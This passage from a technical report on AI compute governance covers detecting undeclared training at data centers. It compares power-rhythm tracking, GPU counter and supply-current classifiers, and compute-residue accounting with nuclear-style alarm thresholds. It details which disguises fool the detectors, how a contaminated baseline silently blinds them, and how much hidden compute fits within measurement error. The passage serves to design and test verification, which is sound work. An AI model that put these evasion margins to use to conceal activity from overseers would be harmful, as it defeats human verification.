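Small jobs are the main weakness of this method for monitoring agent research. The simulated background included small training runs in every case, so the threshold treats them as normal. Kimpson and colleagues tested main jobs as small as 20 percent of the load, and the method still found every run. At the example site, where a panel feeds about 280 chips, that share would be 56 chips, while an experiment on eight chips would be only about 3 percent of the load. Training on a single chip produces almost no rhythm to find, because the chip doesn't exchange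 data with others. On one A100, the power varied by only about 0.4 percent with each iteration.

### Learning from examples of training

For small jobs, a verifier needs readings from individual chips. One approach is to train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples how to sort new recordings. Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs of training, inference and non-AI work on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, in machines with up to eight GPUs. They calculated 166 features, such as averages, variation and repetition, from each 30 seconds of readings of nine basic counters, taken once a second. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, separated training from other work.

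The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time and mistook 3.1 percent of other work for training. If 7,000 of the example site's chips ran only inference, checking each one once would wrongly flag about 217 of them. To see whether the classifier worked on unfamiliar hardware, Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth. Its accuracy on undisguised work was above 99 percent each time.

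They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier, ending with 20 families of disguise. Even without examples from a family, the classifier detected at least 90 percent of the work in 15 of them. For two of the other five, the disguiser had full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. On average, the retrained classifier caught 43 percent of one, the lowest rate for any family, and 87 percent of the other. When it had examples of a disguise, it caught every case. Jobs spread over several GPUs were easier to detect, with a rate of at least 99.6 percent for every disguise.

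On a desktop computer, some disguises also made the CPU work harder, which raised the power used by everything except the GPU from 68–80 watts to 180–230 watts. A wall meter measures this extra power, but the GPU's counters don't. A verifier could look for a similar excess by comparing the counters with its rack or panel readings.

These methods all depend on trustworthy counters, which today's chips can't guarantee. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the cables that supply one H200. The probe measured changes in the current about ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and 680 of disguised training. Their classifier used 30 features that describe the shape of the signal but not its strength. It distinguished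 training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on language models that were not among its examples.

The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, the step at the end of an iteration that changes the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip draws less current than in the forward and backward passes. Inference doesn't include this step. Accuracy in recognizing it was still about 95 percent at 38,000 readings a second, so millions aren't needed, but a panel meter takes far fewer than 38,000.

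After training on other disguises, the classifier detected at least 99 percent of recordings for three of the four disguises and 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the dip in current during an optimizer update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent, but caused some false alarms on recordings not used to set the rule. In the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown, the disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. A small experiment that normally takes 700 chip-hours would then take between about 970 and 2,300, which makes it easier to find by counting the hours that chips are busy.

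Their inference recordings covered only the processing of prompts, not the generation of replies. Kimpson built two classifiers from their data, tested them on his own recordings, and found that a classifier can fail on work that its examples don't represent well. The classifier built with examples of disguised training mistook every recording of prompt processing for training. The one built without those examples made few such mistakes but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

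### Learning only the permitted work

A verifier can avoid collecting examples of every possible disguise by learning what the declared work looks like and questioning everything else. Scher and Thiergart proposed such a check, and option C in Baker and colleagues' scheme relies on a similar comparison. Kimpson tested it in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, with a probe on one H200 and 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was reading prompts, writing replies and idling. The method has five steps:

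1. Record each kind of declared work, on more than one day if possible.
2. Divide the recordings into five-second windows and calculate 25 features of the shape of the current.
3. Fit an isolation forest, a program that repeatedly splits the windows at random values of random features. An unusual window ends up alone after only a few splits and gets a high score.
4. Record more declared work on another day and set the threshold at the score that 5 percent of its windows exceed.
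5. Score new windows every second, and raise an alarm when three of five successive windows are over the threshold.

Although the program received no examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds.

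The test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. The test included only about half an hour of reply writing and no prompt reading. With so little data, the true rate for writing could be as high as 6.3 false alarms per hour on each chip. The scores also overlapped slightly, with declared work between 0.39 and 0.68 and everything else between 0.66 and 0.71.

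The method depends on the quality of its reference, the set of recordings from steps 1 and 4. Kimpson tested what happens when declared work is left out of it. When the reference contained only reply writing, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of declared idle time, a failure nobody could overlook. When Kimpson used idle time to set the threshold but left it out of the examples in step 3, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarm on declared work, so it appeared to be working well.

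Even a small share of training during the reference recordings can cause the same silent failure, so the verifier has to witness the recordings and make sure that nothing else is running. Kimpson also recommends running known training from time to time to check whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged 100 percent of such training, while the one with the raised threshold flagged 0.17 percent. In one case, however, the monitor still flagged ordinary training but missed a hidden run that looked more like inference, so the test training should resemble the kind the verifier is worried about.

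A reference recorded in a single session isn't enough. One made from about four minutes of one day's reply writing flagged 29 percent of the reply writing from other days as unfamiliar, compared with 11 percent of the rest of the same run. Kimpson tested only one small model and doesn't know how much larger the reference would have to be for the example site, which might serve several models with many prompt lengths and batch sizes.

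### What each method needs from the operator

| Method | Sensors at the example site | What the operator has to provide | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on chip counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | Counters already in the 10,000 chips | Readings that its own software can't change | The chip is probably training |
| Classifier on supply current (Gargiulo and Kulp) | One probe per monitored chip | Access to the chip's power cables | The chip is probably training |
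| Tracking the rhythm (Kimpson and colleagues) | About 36 fast panel meters | A place for each meter between the chips and any batteries, and readings known to be free of large training runs | The power has a steady rhythm like that of training |
| Signatures of permitted work (Kimpson) | One probe per monitored chip | Cable access, a complete list of workloads, and supervised recordings of each | The chip is doing something undeclared |

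Tracking the rhythm requires the least from the operator, and using signatures of permitted work requires the most. If an operator leaves a legitimate workload off the list of permitted work, that workload will set off alarms whenever it runs. Operators therefore have a reason to keep their declarations complete, which also helps the rest of the reconciliation.

In Kimpson's tests, the signature monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during non-AI work, while a classifier raised no alarms. The monitor's alarms are correct if the operator has promised to declare everything, but most of them would waste the inspectors' time if the rule forbids only training.

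Putting a probe on every chip is expensive at a large site, but a verifier can monitor a sample. Suppose it installs 300 probes at the example site, each in a different server. An experiment that uses all eight chips of one server has a 24 percent chance of running on a monitored server. If the verifier moves the probes at random every month and five such experiments run in five different months, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one runs on a monitored server. Tracking the rhythm at the panels could cover the larger jobs.

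### Heat is slower than power

*ETCInfer* (2026) sets a GPU's heat output equal to its power draw. In principle, heat therefore follows the same pattern as power, but the pattern reaches a sensor late and blurred. In the model used by *HeatCache* (2026), heat passes from the chip to its package, then to the coolant and the radiator, and each stage stores some of it.

*Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) fitted a simpler model to measurements of GPUs running inference. In that model, a chip's temperature moves about 63 percent of the way to its new level in 25 seconds. A lasting 400-watt increase in power draw would eventually make the chip about 16 °C hotter. If the draw alternated between 720 and 320 watts every second, as in the earlier example, the temperature would rise and fall by only about 0.13 °C. That is much less than the model's error of over 1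 °C, so temperature readings can't be used to detect the rhythm of training.

Slower differences between training and inference remain detectable. *Energon* (2025) recorded the temperature of data-center GPUs for 120 seconds while they ran different language models. The temperature rose gradually, at a rate that depended on the model's size. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) reports that inference used less power on average and produced less heat than training, although its peaks remained high. If the log lists a row of racks as running light inference but the row stays as hot as a training row for days, the discrepancy is worth investigating.

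Heat is weak evidence of the type of work because a busy inference server can also run hot. The signal is even slower in the coolant, because the water at the example site may take five minutes to go around the loop. Temperature is most useful when combined with other measurements, as in Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which used it as one of nine counters.

### Loads that look like training, and training that does not

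The high detection rate at the facility level comes entirely from simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues used published figures for real data centers to simulate training, but they designed the inference part themselves and did not check it against measurements. Wang and colleagues recorded traces that could help to test that part, since they show that steady inference can have its own rhythm. But their main fine-tuning runs used only four GPUs each, far fewer than a whole facility has. The two current-probe studies both tested H200 GPUs one at a time, and nobody has yet shown that a reference or classifier from one H200 works on thousands of chips.

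Harmless work can also be flagged as training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model, including inference requests arriving in regular waves, a non-AI calculation with a similar cycle, and a power controller that switches back and forth. Three classifiers that used more features than the rhythm alone each misclassified all five loads as training at least 97 percent of the time. Kimpson and colleagues also found such a rhythm in real hardware: the power management of the A100 they measured produced one between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz whenever the load varied. They suggest keeping a list of known rhythms for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. But training at a listed frequency would then be easy to dismiss as harmless.

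No meter can show that a model learned anything. One of the five loads carried out every step of training and then discarded the result, and it drew the same power as real training. An honest operator would seldom run such a load except as a test.

The search can also miss training. It covers 0.3 to 1.7 hertz, but *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives iteration times of one to ten seconds for large runs on H100 chips, and a ten-second iteration repeats at 0.1 hertz. The verifier can extend the range downward by using longer frames. Asynchronous training, where chips don't wait for one another, has little or no steady rhythm and is harder to recognize. The three classifiers caught between 47 and 100 percent of the simulated cases. Choukse and colleagues note that training this way can make the model less accurate, which gives developers a reason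 to avoid it.

A site with permission to train is harder to monitor than one with permission only for inference. The example site's declared training job would produce a regular pattern in the building's power all month, and a second run could be hard to separate from it. The verifier would do better to look at the panels that supply chips the scheduler's log lists as running only inference. The verifier would still need the total chip-hours and energy to judge how large an undeclared run was.

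## Accounting for legitimate compute that the logs do not explain

Even if the operator hides nothing, the example site's declared work will not account for all of its chips' time. Training jobs crash and repeat steps, fast machines wait for slow ones, technicians test repaired servers, and some chips sit idle. All of this takes chip-hours or electricity, and little of it appears in an agent's log. The verifier has to know how large this legitimate gap normally is, because a smaller amount of hidden work could be mistaken for part of it.

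The residue depends on the utilization the verifier uses to convert operations into chip-hours. The 40 percent calculated for the site's training job was a 29-day average, so it already includes every crash and delay. Suppose the verifier re-executes part of the job and finds that it runs at 45 percent when nothing goes wrong. At that rate, the job accounts for 1.85 million chip-hours instead of 2.08 million, and the other 230,000 need an explanation. With the model calls counted at 30 percent utilization, the declared work accounts for 77.2 percent of the site's capacity. The other 22.8 percent, or 1.64 million chip-hours, is idle time, overhead or hidden work.

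*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) describes how Google separates such losses by measuring whether all the chips a job needs were available at the same time, whether the job then made progress, and how well the program used the chips while it ran. A verifier who keeps these measurements separate is less likely to count a loss twice, once as downtime and again as low utilization.

### Crashes and repeated work

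When one chip fails in a large training job, the others usually have to stop as well. The scheduler finds a replacement, the software loads the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), and the job repeats all the steps since then. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, derive a formula for the loss. Without the time needed to write checkpoints, it is approximately

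share of time lost ≈ failures per hour × (restart time + half the time between checkpoints)

The last term is a half because a crash comes, on average, midway between two checkpoints. Kokolis and colleagues had 11 months of data from two Meta research clusters with 24,000 A100 chips in total. One cluster had 6.5 failures per thousand server-days and the other had 2.34. The example site's training job uses 375 servers, so at the higher rate it would crash about 2.4 times a day. With hourly checkpoints and ten-minute restarts, it would lose 6.8 percent of its time at the higher rate and 2.4 percent at the lower rate.

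The best-known older figures come from Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3, which trained on 16,384 H100 chips for 54 days. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that hardware failed about every 2.78 hours during that run. ByteDance's own system kept a job on 9,600 chips productive for up to 97 percent of the time over three months.

Later reports vary widely in the share of time spent on productive training. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google's chips spent 93.4 percent of the run computing, but about 4.5 percent of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks, so about 89 percent of the run went to steps that advanced the training. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports 97 percent on a similar measure for Gemini 1.0, which trained at a smaller scale. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation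 Systems* (2026) found that six recommendation models were productive for 59 to 85 percent of the time before engineers improved the process, and for 80 to 93 percent afterward. Recovery from failures was the largest source of lost time for every model.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives the most detailed recent account. Its main training run used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days and recovered from 103 interruptions, taking a median of 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step. Only 77.0 percent of the time went into steps that remained in the final model. The run was also paused for 1.7 days while the cluster was used for something else. A log that recorded only the job's start and end would count those 1.7 days, about 250,000 chip-hours, as training. Operators should therefore record pauses as well as start and end times.

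Some failures make a job stall for a long time instead of crashing. In *FailBench* (2026), the surviving processes waited for the failed one until a 600-second limit expired. Wan and colleagues describe limits of 30 or 60 minutes, during which a stalled job writes nothing to its log. At the example site, a one-hour stall of the training job would use 3,000 chip-hours, as much as four small experiments.

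Crashes are a poor explanation for unexplained activity on a single server. In the Meta clusters, jobs on eight chips ran for 47.7 days on average before a failure, compared with 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 chips. An operator who attributes many small gaps to hardware failures should be able to show repair records for them.

### Slow machines, startup and warm-up

A training job can only go as fast as its slowest part. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,079 ByteDance jobs from early 2024, each on at least 128 chips. By simulating the same jobs without delays, the researchers estimated that waiting wasted 10.4 percent of the allocated chip-hours. The delays usually arose because the software had divided the work unevenly, given some chips longer texts than others, or paused to clear unused memory, and seldom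 because of faulty machines. Re-execution would reproduce some of these delays, so the verifier should count as overhead only those missing from the rerun.

Starting a job also takes chip time, because the servers have to load software, install packages and read the checkpoint. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) reports that startup wasted more than 4,700 chip-hours a day in one ByteDance cluster, which would be 2 percent of the example site's daily capacity. One job on 4,864 chips started from scratch 26 times in 21 hours, and ten of those starts were for debugging. If each start took five minutes, the job spent about a tenth of the 21 hours starting up. Waiting in the scheduler's queue takes no chip time, because the job has no chips yet.

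A restarted job may also run slowly at first. After a typical interruption, the Beam run needed 34 minutes to return to 90 percent of its normal speed and 50 minutes to reach 95 percent. This warm-up lowered its average utilization from 21 to 18 percent, so about 14 percent of the time spent on training steps was lost. The 77.0 percent figure doesn't include this loss, so a verifier who allowed only for interruptions would find too many chip-hours unexplained. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* also lists slow data loading and inefficient compilation (translating a program into instructions for the chip) among the causes of lost time.

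### Tests, debugging and abandoned calls

Routine health checks take almost no chip time. The Meta clusters ran them every five minutes while jobs were running. Tests after a repair take longer. At Reflection, a repaired or new server must pass a 2-to-2.5-hour test that puts its chips under heavy load. At 6.5 failures per thousand server-days, the example site would have about 240 failures in 30 days. If each led to a 2.5-hour test of eight chips, the tests would take 4,900 chip-hours, or 0.07 percent of capacity. Testing every server once a month would add another 25,000 chip-hours.

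Repairs also take servers out of use. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) estimates that servers in a cluster of A100 and H100 chips were available 99.5 percent of the time. At the example site, the remaining 0.5 percent would be 36,000 chip-hours. If the inventory already records a chip as broken, the verifier must not subtract that chip's downtime again.

Debugging is harder to estimate because engineers start a job, watch it for a few minutes, change the code and start again, often outside the system that records an agent's work. More than 90 percent of the jobs in the Meta clusters were smaller than one server, but they used less than 10 percent of the chip time. Many of these were ordinary development or evaluation jobs, so debugging alone used a smaller share.

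Model calls use compute that the logs do not explain when a user cancels a request or when software rejects a reply and asks again, as SWE-agent does. By then, the chip has processed the prompt and perhaps generated most of the reply. If 1 to 5 percent of the chip time for the example site's calls goes into such work without being logged, the unlogged work takes up roughly 0.5 to 2.5 percent of the site's capacity.

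Padding is another kind of work that nobody requested. It includes the zeros in incomplete blocks and can also include empty tokens, which software may add to shorter texts when it processes texts of different lengths together. At the 2 to 3 percent that Pedersen and colleagues measured, the zeros alone would add about 1.4 to 2.1 × 10^23 operations to the site's declared work. Padding adds no unexplained chip-hours if the verifier's rerun used the same padding, because the steady rate already includes it.

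### Chips that are on but idle

Idle time is probably the largest item at most sites. In the Meta clusters, an average of 83 and 85 percent of chips were running jobs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a median GPU utilization of about 52 percent in Microsoft's production clusters, but that is a different measure, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Some idle chips are spares. Wan and colleagues kept four spare machines for a job on 1,024 machines, or 0.4 percent. *Story of Two GPUs* calculates that a job on 800 chips would need 20 percent more chips if recovery took 40 minutes and the chance of a chip failure was 1 percent per hour. At these two percentages, the example site's training job would need 12 or 600 spare chips.

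A chip assigned to a running job can also do almost nothing. For *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the power and activity of 756 chips at a university every second for 31 days. In jobs of at least two hours, the chips had no program loaded 24 percent of the time. For another 15 percent, a program was loaded but showed almost no activity for at least five seconds at a time. The chips used 7 percent of the jobs' energy in the first state and 10 percent in the second.

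A chip waiting with a program loaded draws more power than an empty one because the program keeps its clock speed high. One L40S chip drew around 110 watts while waiting, compared with 35 watts when empty. In a controlled test, power stayed high even after 34 minutes of waiting. Chips that serve models are especially affected because requests arrive irregularly. In the university's serving jobs, chips spent 61 percent of their loaded time waiting.

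The estimate of expected energy for the example site assumed that every idle chip draws 100 watts. Suppose chips with a model loaded draw 200 watts while waiting, and this waiting makes up 10 percent of all chip-hours. The racks would then use 72 MWh more than the verifier expected, which is as much extra energy as 144,000 chip-hours of hidden training on otherwise idle chips would use. The verifier should measure idle power on the site's own hardware, both with and without a model loaded.

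### Clocks that disagree

If a server's clock is one minute behind the scheduler's, the counters will show each job starting and ending a minute earlier than the log does. The first minute of activity will then match no logged job, and the last logged minute will have no activity. These errors cancel in a monthly total, but a list of unexplained activity will still include the first minute of every job. If 1,800 eight-chip jobs a day had this error, the list would contain 7,200 chip-hours after 30 days, or 0.1 percent of capacity. The profiling tool that Lin and colleagues used avoids the problem by regularly synchronizing the clocks of all machines in a job.

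### Lost chip-hours, operations and energy

One event can affect the three measures differently. All the examples in the table except the server test are based on the example site's 3,000-chip training job. The energy figures cover only the chips.

| Event | Chip-hours to explain | Extra operations | Energy above an empty chip's idle draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute wait for a restart | 500 | None | Little |
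| Half an hour of repeated steps | 1,500 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 840 kWh |
| A slow machine that makes an hour's work take 10% longer | 300 | None | Some, while the other chips wait |
| Padding of 3% during one hour | None, if the rerun has it too | 1.5 × 10^20 | About 50 kWh, unless the rerun includes it |
| One hour of waiting with a model loaded, at 200 W | 3,000 | None | 300 kWh |
| A 2.5-hour test of one eight-chip server | 20 | Up to 7 × 10^19 | About 10 kWh |
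| A clock that is one minute off | 50 at each end, with opposite signs | None | None |

The verifier can use these differences to check an operator's explanation. If the operator attributes 1,500 unexplained chip-hours to a stalled job, the counters should show almost no arithmetic. If they show 2.4 × 10^21 operations, a stall can't be the reason, but repeated steps could be. Repeated steps give the same readings as training on every sensor, so the verifier needs the job's record of step numbers and checkpoints to distinguish them from a second, undeclared run.

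A chip recorded as idle may still have done arithmetic. *Gemini* (2023) mentions programs that scan idle machines for hardware that silently gives wrong results. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes similar checks that run during idle moments in the training job itself. The checks within the job add operations and energy use but no chip-hours. An honest operator who reported scanned machines as idle would seem to have concealed something, so the log should list such scans as tests.

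### The noise floor of the example site

The following table adds up these losses as shares of the site's 7.2 million chip-hours. The training job occupies about 30 percent of capacity, so a loss of 10 percent of its time counts as 3 percent. The values are invented, but most of the ranges draw on the published figures above. The last column assumes that the operator records each category separately and that the verifier can check most of it.

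| Source | Low | High | Basis for the range | Still unexplained with separate records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for restarts | 0.3% | 2.1% | 1 to 7% of training time | 0.1% |
| Repeated steps | 0.6% | 3.0% | 2 to 10% of training time | 0.1% |
| Slow machines | 0.6% | 3.0% | 2 to 10% of training time | 0.5% |
| Startup and warm-up | 0.3% | 4.2% | 1 to 14% of training time | 0.3% |
| Repairs and tests | 0.1% | 0.9% | Failure rates, test length and availability | 0.1% |
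| Debugging | 0.5% | 4.0% | Assumption | 0.3% |
| Cancelled and retried calls | 0.5% | 2.5% | 1 to 5% of the calls' chip time | 0.3% |
| Idle chips | 5.0% | 17.0% | Up to the idle share in the Meta clusters | 0.2% |
| Clock errors | 0.0% | 0.1% | Up to 1,800 one-minute errors a day | 0.1% |
| **Total** | **7.9%** | **36.8%** | | **2.0%** |

The high values can't all be true at once, because the declared work leaves only 22.8 percent of capacity. But that share is well inside the range, so a verifier without further records would have to accept that legitimate causes might explain all of it. The noise floor would then be 1.64 million chip-hours, enough for about 2,300 experiments of 700 chip-hours each. Separate records lower it to 2.0 percent of capacity, or 144,000 chip-hours, which is still enough for about 200 experiments. The calculation of how much hidden compute the comparison would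 reveal starts from this lower figure.

Most of the improvement comes from idle time, which is the largest category and one of the easiest to check. The scheduler's log lists the free chips, whose counters should show almost no activity and whose power readings should stay near idle level. For restarts, the scheduler can record when a job stopped and when it completed its first new step. The model server can save a call's token count even if the user cancels the call. For hardware tests, the operator and the verifier can agree on a standard program with a known running time and energy use, so the log needs only the server, the time and the result.

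Slow machines leave the largest remainder in the table because nobody can directly observe how fast a job would have run without them. Lin and colleagues had to reconstruct that speed from detailed timings of a sample of steps. An operator could share such timings, but they would reveal how it divides its model among the chips.

### Categories that nobody can check

Labeling compute does not show how it was used. Suppose the example site's operator reports that 2 percent of capacity went to debugging but has kept neither the code nor the results. The unexplained total would fall by 144,000 chip-hours, but the verifier would know no more than before. The operator could have used those chip-hours for hidden experiments, which would look much like real debugging because both consist of short training jobs on a few chips with frequent changes to the code.

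Under Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting, chip-hours in a category that the verifier can't check would count as unverified, whatever the category is called. The verifier could agree to a limit for the category, such as 0.3 percent of capacity, and treat anything above it as unexplained. That limit would still leave room for about 30 small experiments. The operator can avoid the problem by running debugging sessions through the normal scheduler and keeping the code, so that the verifier can rerun a random sample.

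Broad categories have the same weakness. An entry such as "maintenance, 1.5 percent" could combine a few hours of real tests with a lot of other activity. If each server and each test has its own entry, the verifier can compare the entries with repair records and the counters. Too much detail creates extra work, however, because honest staff sometimes mislabel jobs, and each mistake produces another discrepancy to follow up.

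### Measuring a site's normal residue

Published figures are a rough guide to a particular site, so the verifier should measure its residue directly. During a baseline period of several weeks, inspectors would re-execute far more of the declared work than usual, observe repairs and restarts, and check the idle chips. The compute that remains unexplained at the end is the site's normal residue. The period should include the workloads the site will run later, because the residue measured during steady training is a poor estimate of the residue during debugging or irregular model calls.

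The normal residue also changes over time. On the larger Meta cluster, the failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per thousand server-days within a year. By the formula above, the example site's training job would lose 2.6 percent of its time at the lowest rate and 18 percent at the highest. Some of the increases came after Meta introduced new health checks, which detected faults that had probably been there before.

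New hardware usually becomes more productive over time. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of up to 2,144 recently introduced accelerators, where the average recovery time for jobs fell from 2.52 hours in March to 0.16 hours in July. The productive share of the Beam run rose from 73.2 to 92.3 percent after engineers installed fixes for its last stage. A baseline from before such improvements would allow an operator far more unexplained time than the operator later needed.

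The verifier can reduce this problem by setting the baseline in chip-hours per event instead of as a monthly total. If a restart normally uses up 500 chip-hours of the training job's time and the repair records show 70 restarts, the allowance is 35,000 chip-hours. If the site becomes more reliable, the allowance falls with the number of restarts. The verifier must still confirm that the restarts happened, since an operator would benefit from reporting too many.

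Hidden work during the baseline period is a more serious danger. Suppose legitimate compute that the logs don't explain is 2 percent of the site's capacity, and hidden experiments use another 3 percent while the verifier is measuring the baseline. The verifier would record 5 percent as normal. If the experiments continued at the same level, every later month would match the baseline, and 216,000 chip-hours of hidden work a month would go unnoticed. Kimpson found the same kind of silent failure when training contaminated the reference recordings for his electrical current monitor.

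A baseline that is too high also tends to stay uncorrected. Kimpson and colleagues point out that in their energy test, only a total that is too high is suspicious, because hidden work can only add energy. If the baseline is too low, months with no hidden work will set off alarms and the operator will complain. If it is too high, there are no false alarms to give anyone a reason to look for the mistake.

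Kimpson and colleagues would calibrate their rhythm detector on recordings made at the site while no training was running. A verifier who doesn't trust the operator can't assume that the recordings, or the compute the logs don't explain, are free of training. It is safer to build the baseline from restarts, tests and idle periods that inspectors have checked individually, and to classify the rest as unexplained, not normal.

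The verifier can also compare the site's residue with the residue at other sites that have similar chips and workloads. If the example site's residue is 5 percent and the others have about 2 percent, the operator should explain the difference before the verifier accepts the baseline. The comparison won't reveal hidden work if one operator runs all the sites and hides similar amounts at each. It can also be unfair to a new site, whose hardware may be less reliable, so the verifier could accept a higher allowance for a few months and then measure again.

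## Calculating how much hidden compute the comparison would reveal

Even with good records, about 2 percent of the example site's chip-hours stay unexplained for innocent reasons, so the verifier needs a rule for deciding when the unexplained amount is too large. That rule also determines how much hidden compute the comparison would probably reveal. This is simple to calculate if the operator does nothing to influence the measurements, but an operator who adapts to them can hide much more.

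### From a discrepancy to an alarm

The verifier starts by subtracting what an honest site would leave unexplained:

discrepancy = measured compute − declared compute − expected honest residue

At an honest site the discrepancy averages zero, but it varies from month to month because meters have errors and some months have more crashes than others. The standard deviation, σ, measures this variation. When many small errors add up, the results follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds of them within one σ of the average.

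Suppose the baseline period showed that the example site leaves an average of 144,000 chip-hours a month unexplained, and that σ is 36,000 (an invented figure). The verifier raises an alarm when a month's unexplained chip-hours exceed that average by more than 1.645σ, or 59,000. Five percent of a bell curve lies above that point, so an honest site would set off a false alarm in one month out of 20.

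Hidden work moves the whole curve upward. If the operator hides exactly 59,000 chip-hours, the center of the curve sits on the threshold and the verifier raises an alarm half the time. For a 95 percent chance of an alarm, the center has to lie another 1.645σ above the threshold, so that only 5 percent of results fall below it:

hidden compute for 95 percent detection = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

At the example site this is 118,000 chip-hours, enough for about 170 small experiments. Hiding less can still trigger an alarm, with a chance of 26 percent for one σ of hidden work and 64 percent for two. If the errors in different months were independent, an operator who hid two σ in each of three months would face a 95 percent chance of at least one alarm, while an honest site would have a 14 percent chance of at least one false alarm over the same period.

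The verifier can choose other rates. All rows of the table keep the 95 percent chance of detection.

| False-alarm rate per month | Average time between false alarms at an honest site | Discrepancy needed | Hidden chip-hours at the example site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 months | 2.5σ | 90,000 |
| 5% | 20 months | 3.3σ | 118,000 |
| 1% | 8 years | 4.0σ | 143,000 |
| 0.1% | 83 years | 4.7σ | 170,000 |

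Lowering the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.1 percent makes false alarms 50 times rarer and raises the smallest detectable amount by only 44 percent. For nuclear plants, Lyman (2005) argued in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that inspectors should accept more false alarms in return for a better chance of noticing a theft, as people do at airports. For a data center, the choice depends on how much work each alarm causes for the inspectors and the operator.

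The figure of 118,000 chip-hours is also correct only if the verifier knows the average residue. Suppose the verifier knows only that an honest site could leave up to 144,000 chip-hours unexplained, and this site actually leaves 50,000. The operator can then hide 94,000 chip-hours before the discrepancy rises above zero, which raises the detectable amount to 212,000.

The value of σ is an estimate. Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, simulated how well inspectors can plan with error estimates from earlier inspections. In their example, inspectors had to measure 22 items to reach the 3.3σ standard. Estimates of that number were typically off by 13 when based on only four earlier pairs of measurements, and by 6 to 8 when based on larger earlier samples. A verifier who has watched a site for two months has the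 same problem and should expect the estimate of σ to change as more data comes in.

### Errors that shrink with time and errors that do not

As with the expected energy, a longer comparison reduces random errors but not a shared one, such as a bias in the reference machine. When errors are relative to the total, the two combine as follows:

σ² = (random error per day)² ÷ number of days + (shared error)²

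Burr and colleagues, who work at the International Atomic Energy Agency, use a formula of this kind for nuclear inspections.

Suppose the verifier compares the energy expected from the logs with the 5.04 GWh that the example site's rack meters record each month. This example uses invented error figures of 3 percent for the random error on any one day and 1 percent for the shared error. One chip-hour of hidden training on an otherwise idle chip adds 0.5 kilowatt-hours to the metered energy. The table gives the number of hidden chip-hours that the verifier would detect with 95 percent probability.

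| Length of the comparison | With random error only | With random and shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 33,000 | 35,000 |
| 30 days | 182,000 | 378,000 |
| 360 days | 629,000 | 4.0 million |

The shared error adds little to the uncertainty in a one-day comparison but accounts for nearly all of it over a year. In a year-long comparison, the operator could still hide about 336,000 chip-hours a month, not much less than in a one-month comparison. An even longer comparison would not help, because the amount the operator can hide within the shared error grows as fast as the total compute.

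If the verifier recalibrates against a fresh reference machine each month, and the errors of the twelve machines are independent, the shared error averages out in the same way as the daily noise. The smallest detectable amount of hidden compute for the year then falls from 4.0 million to 1.3 million chip-hours.

According to Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech found that testing every day or every panel separately does not improve the detection of a slow loss and may make it worse. If 182,000 hidden chip-hours are spread evenly over 30 days, a single test of the monthly total has a 95 percent chance of detecting them, counting only random errors. Thirty daily tests with the same overall false-alarm rate have only a 26 percent chance, because each test covers a thirtieth of the hidden work and needs a higher threshold relative to its random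 error.

Daily tests are better than a monthly test at detecting a sudden loss. If the operator hides 45,000 chip-hours on one day, the daily tests detect it with 94 percent probability and the monthly test with 20 percent. The same reasoning applies to how much of the site a test covers. A test of one server is best for detecting an experiment that stays on that server, while a test of the whole site is best for detecting work spread thinly over all the chips. A verifier who doesn't know the pattern can run both kinds of test, with a stricter threshold for each to limit the total number of false alarms.

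### What nuclear accounting contributes

Nuclear inspectors have used such tests for decades. At each plant, they compare the material that the records say should be there with the material that is there:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

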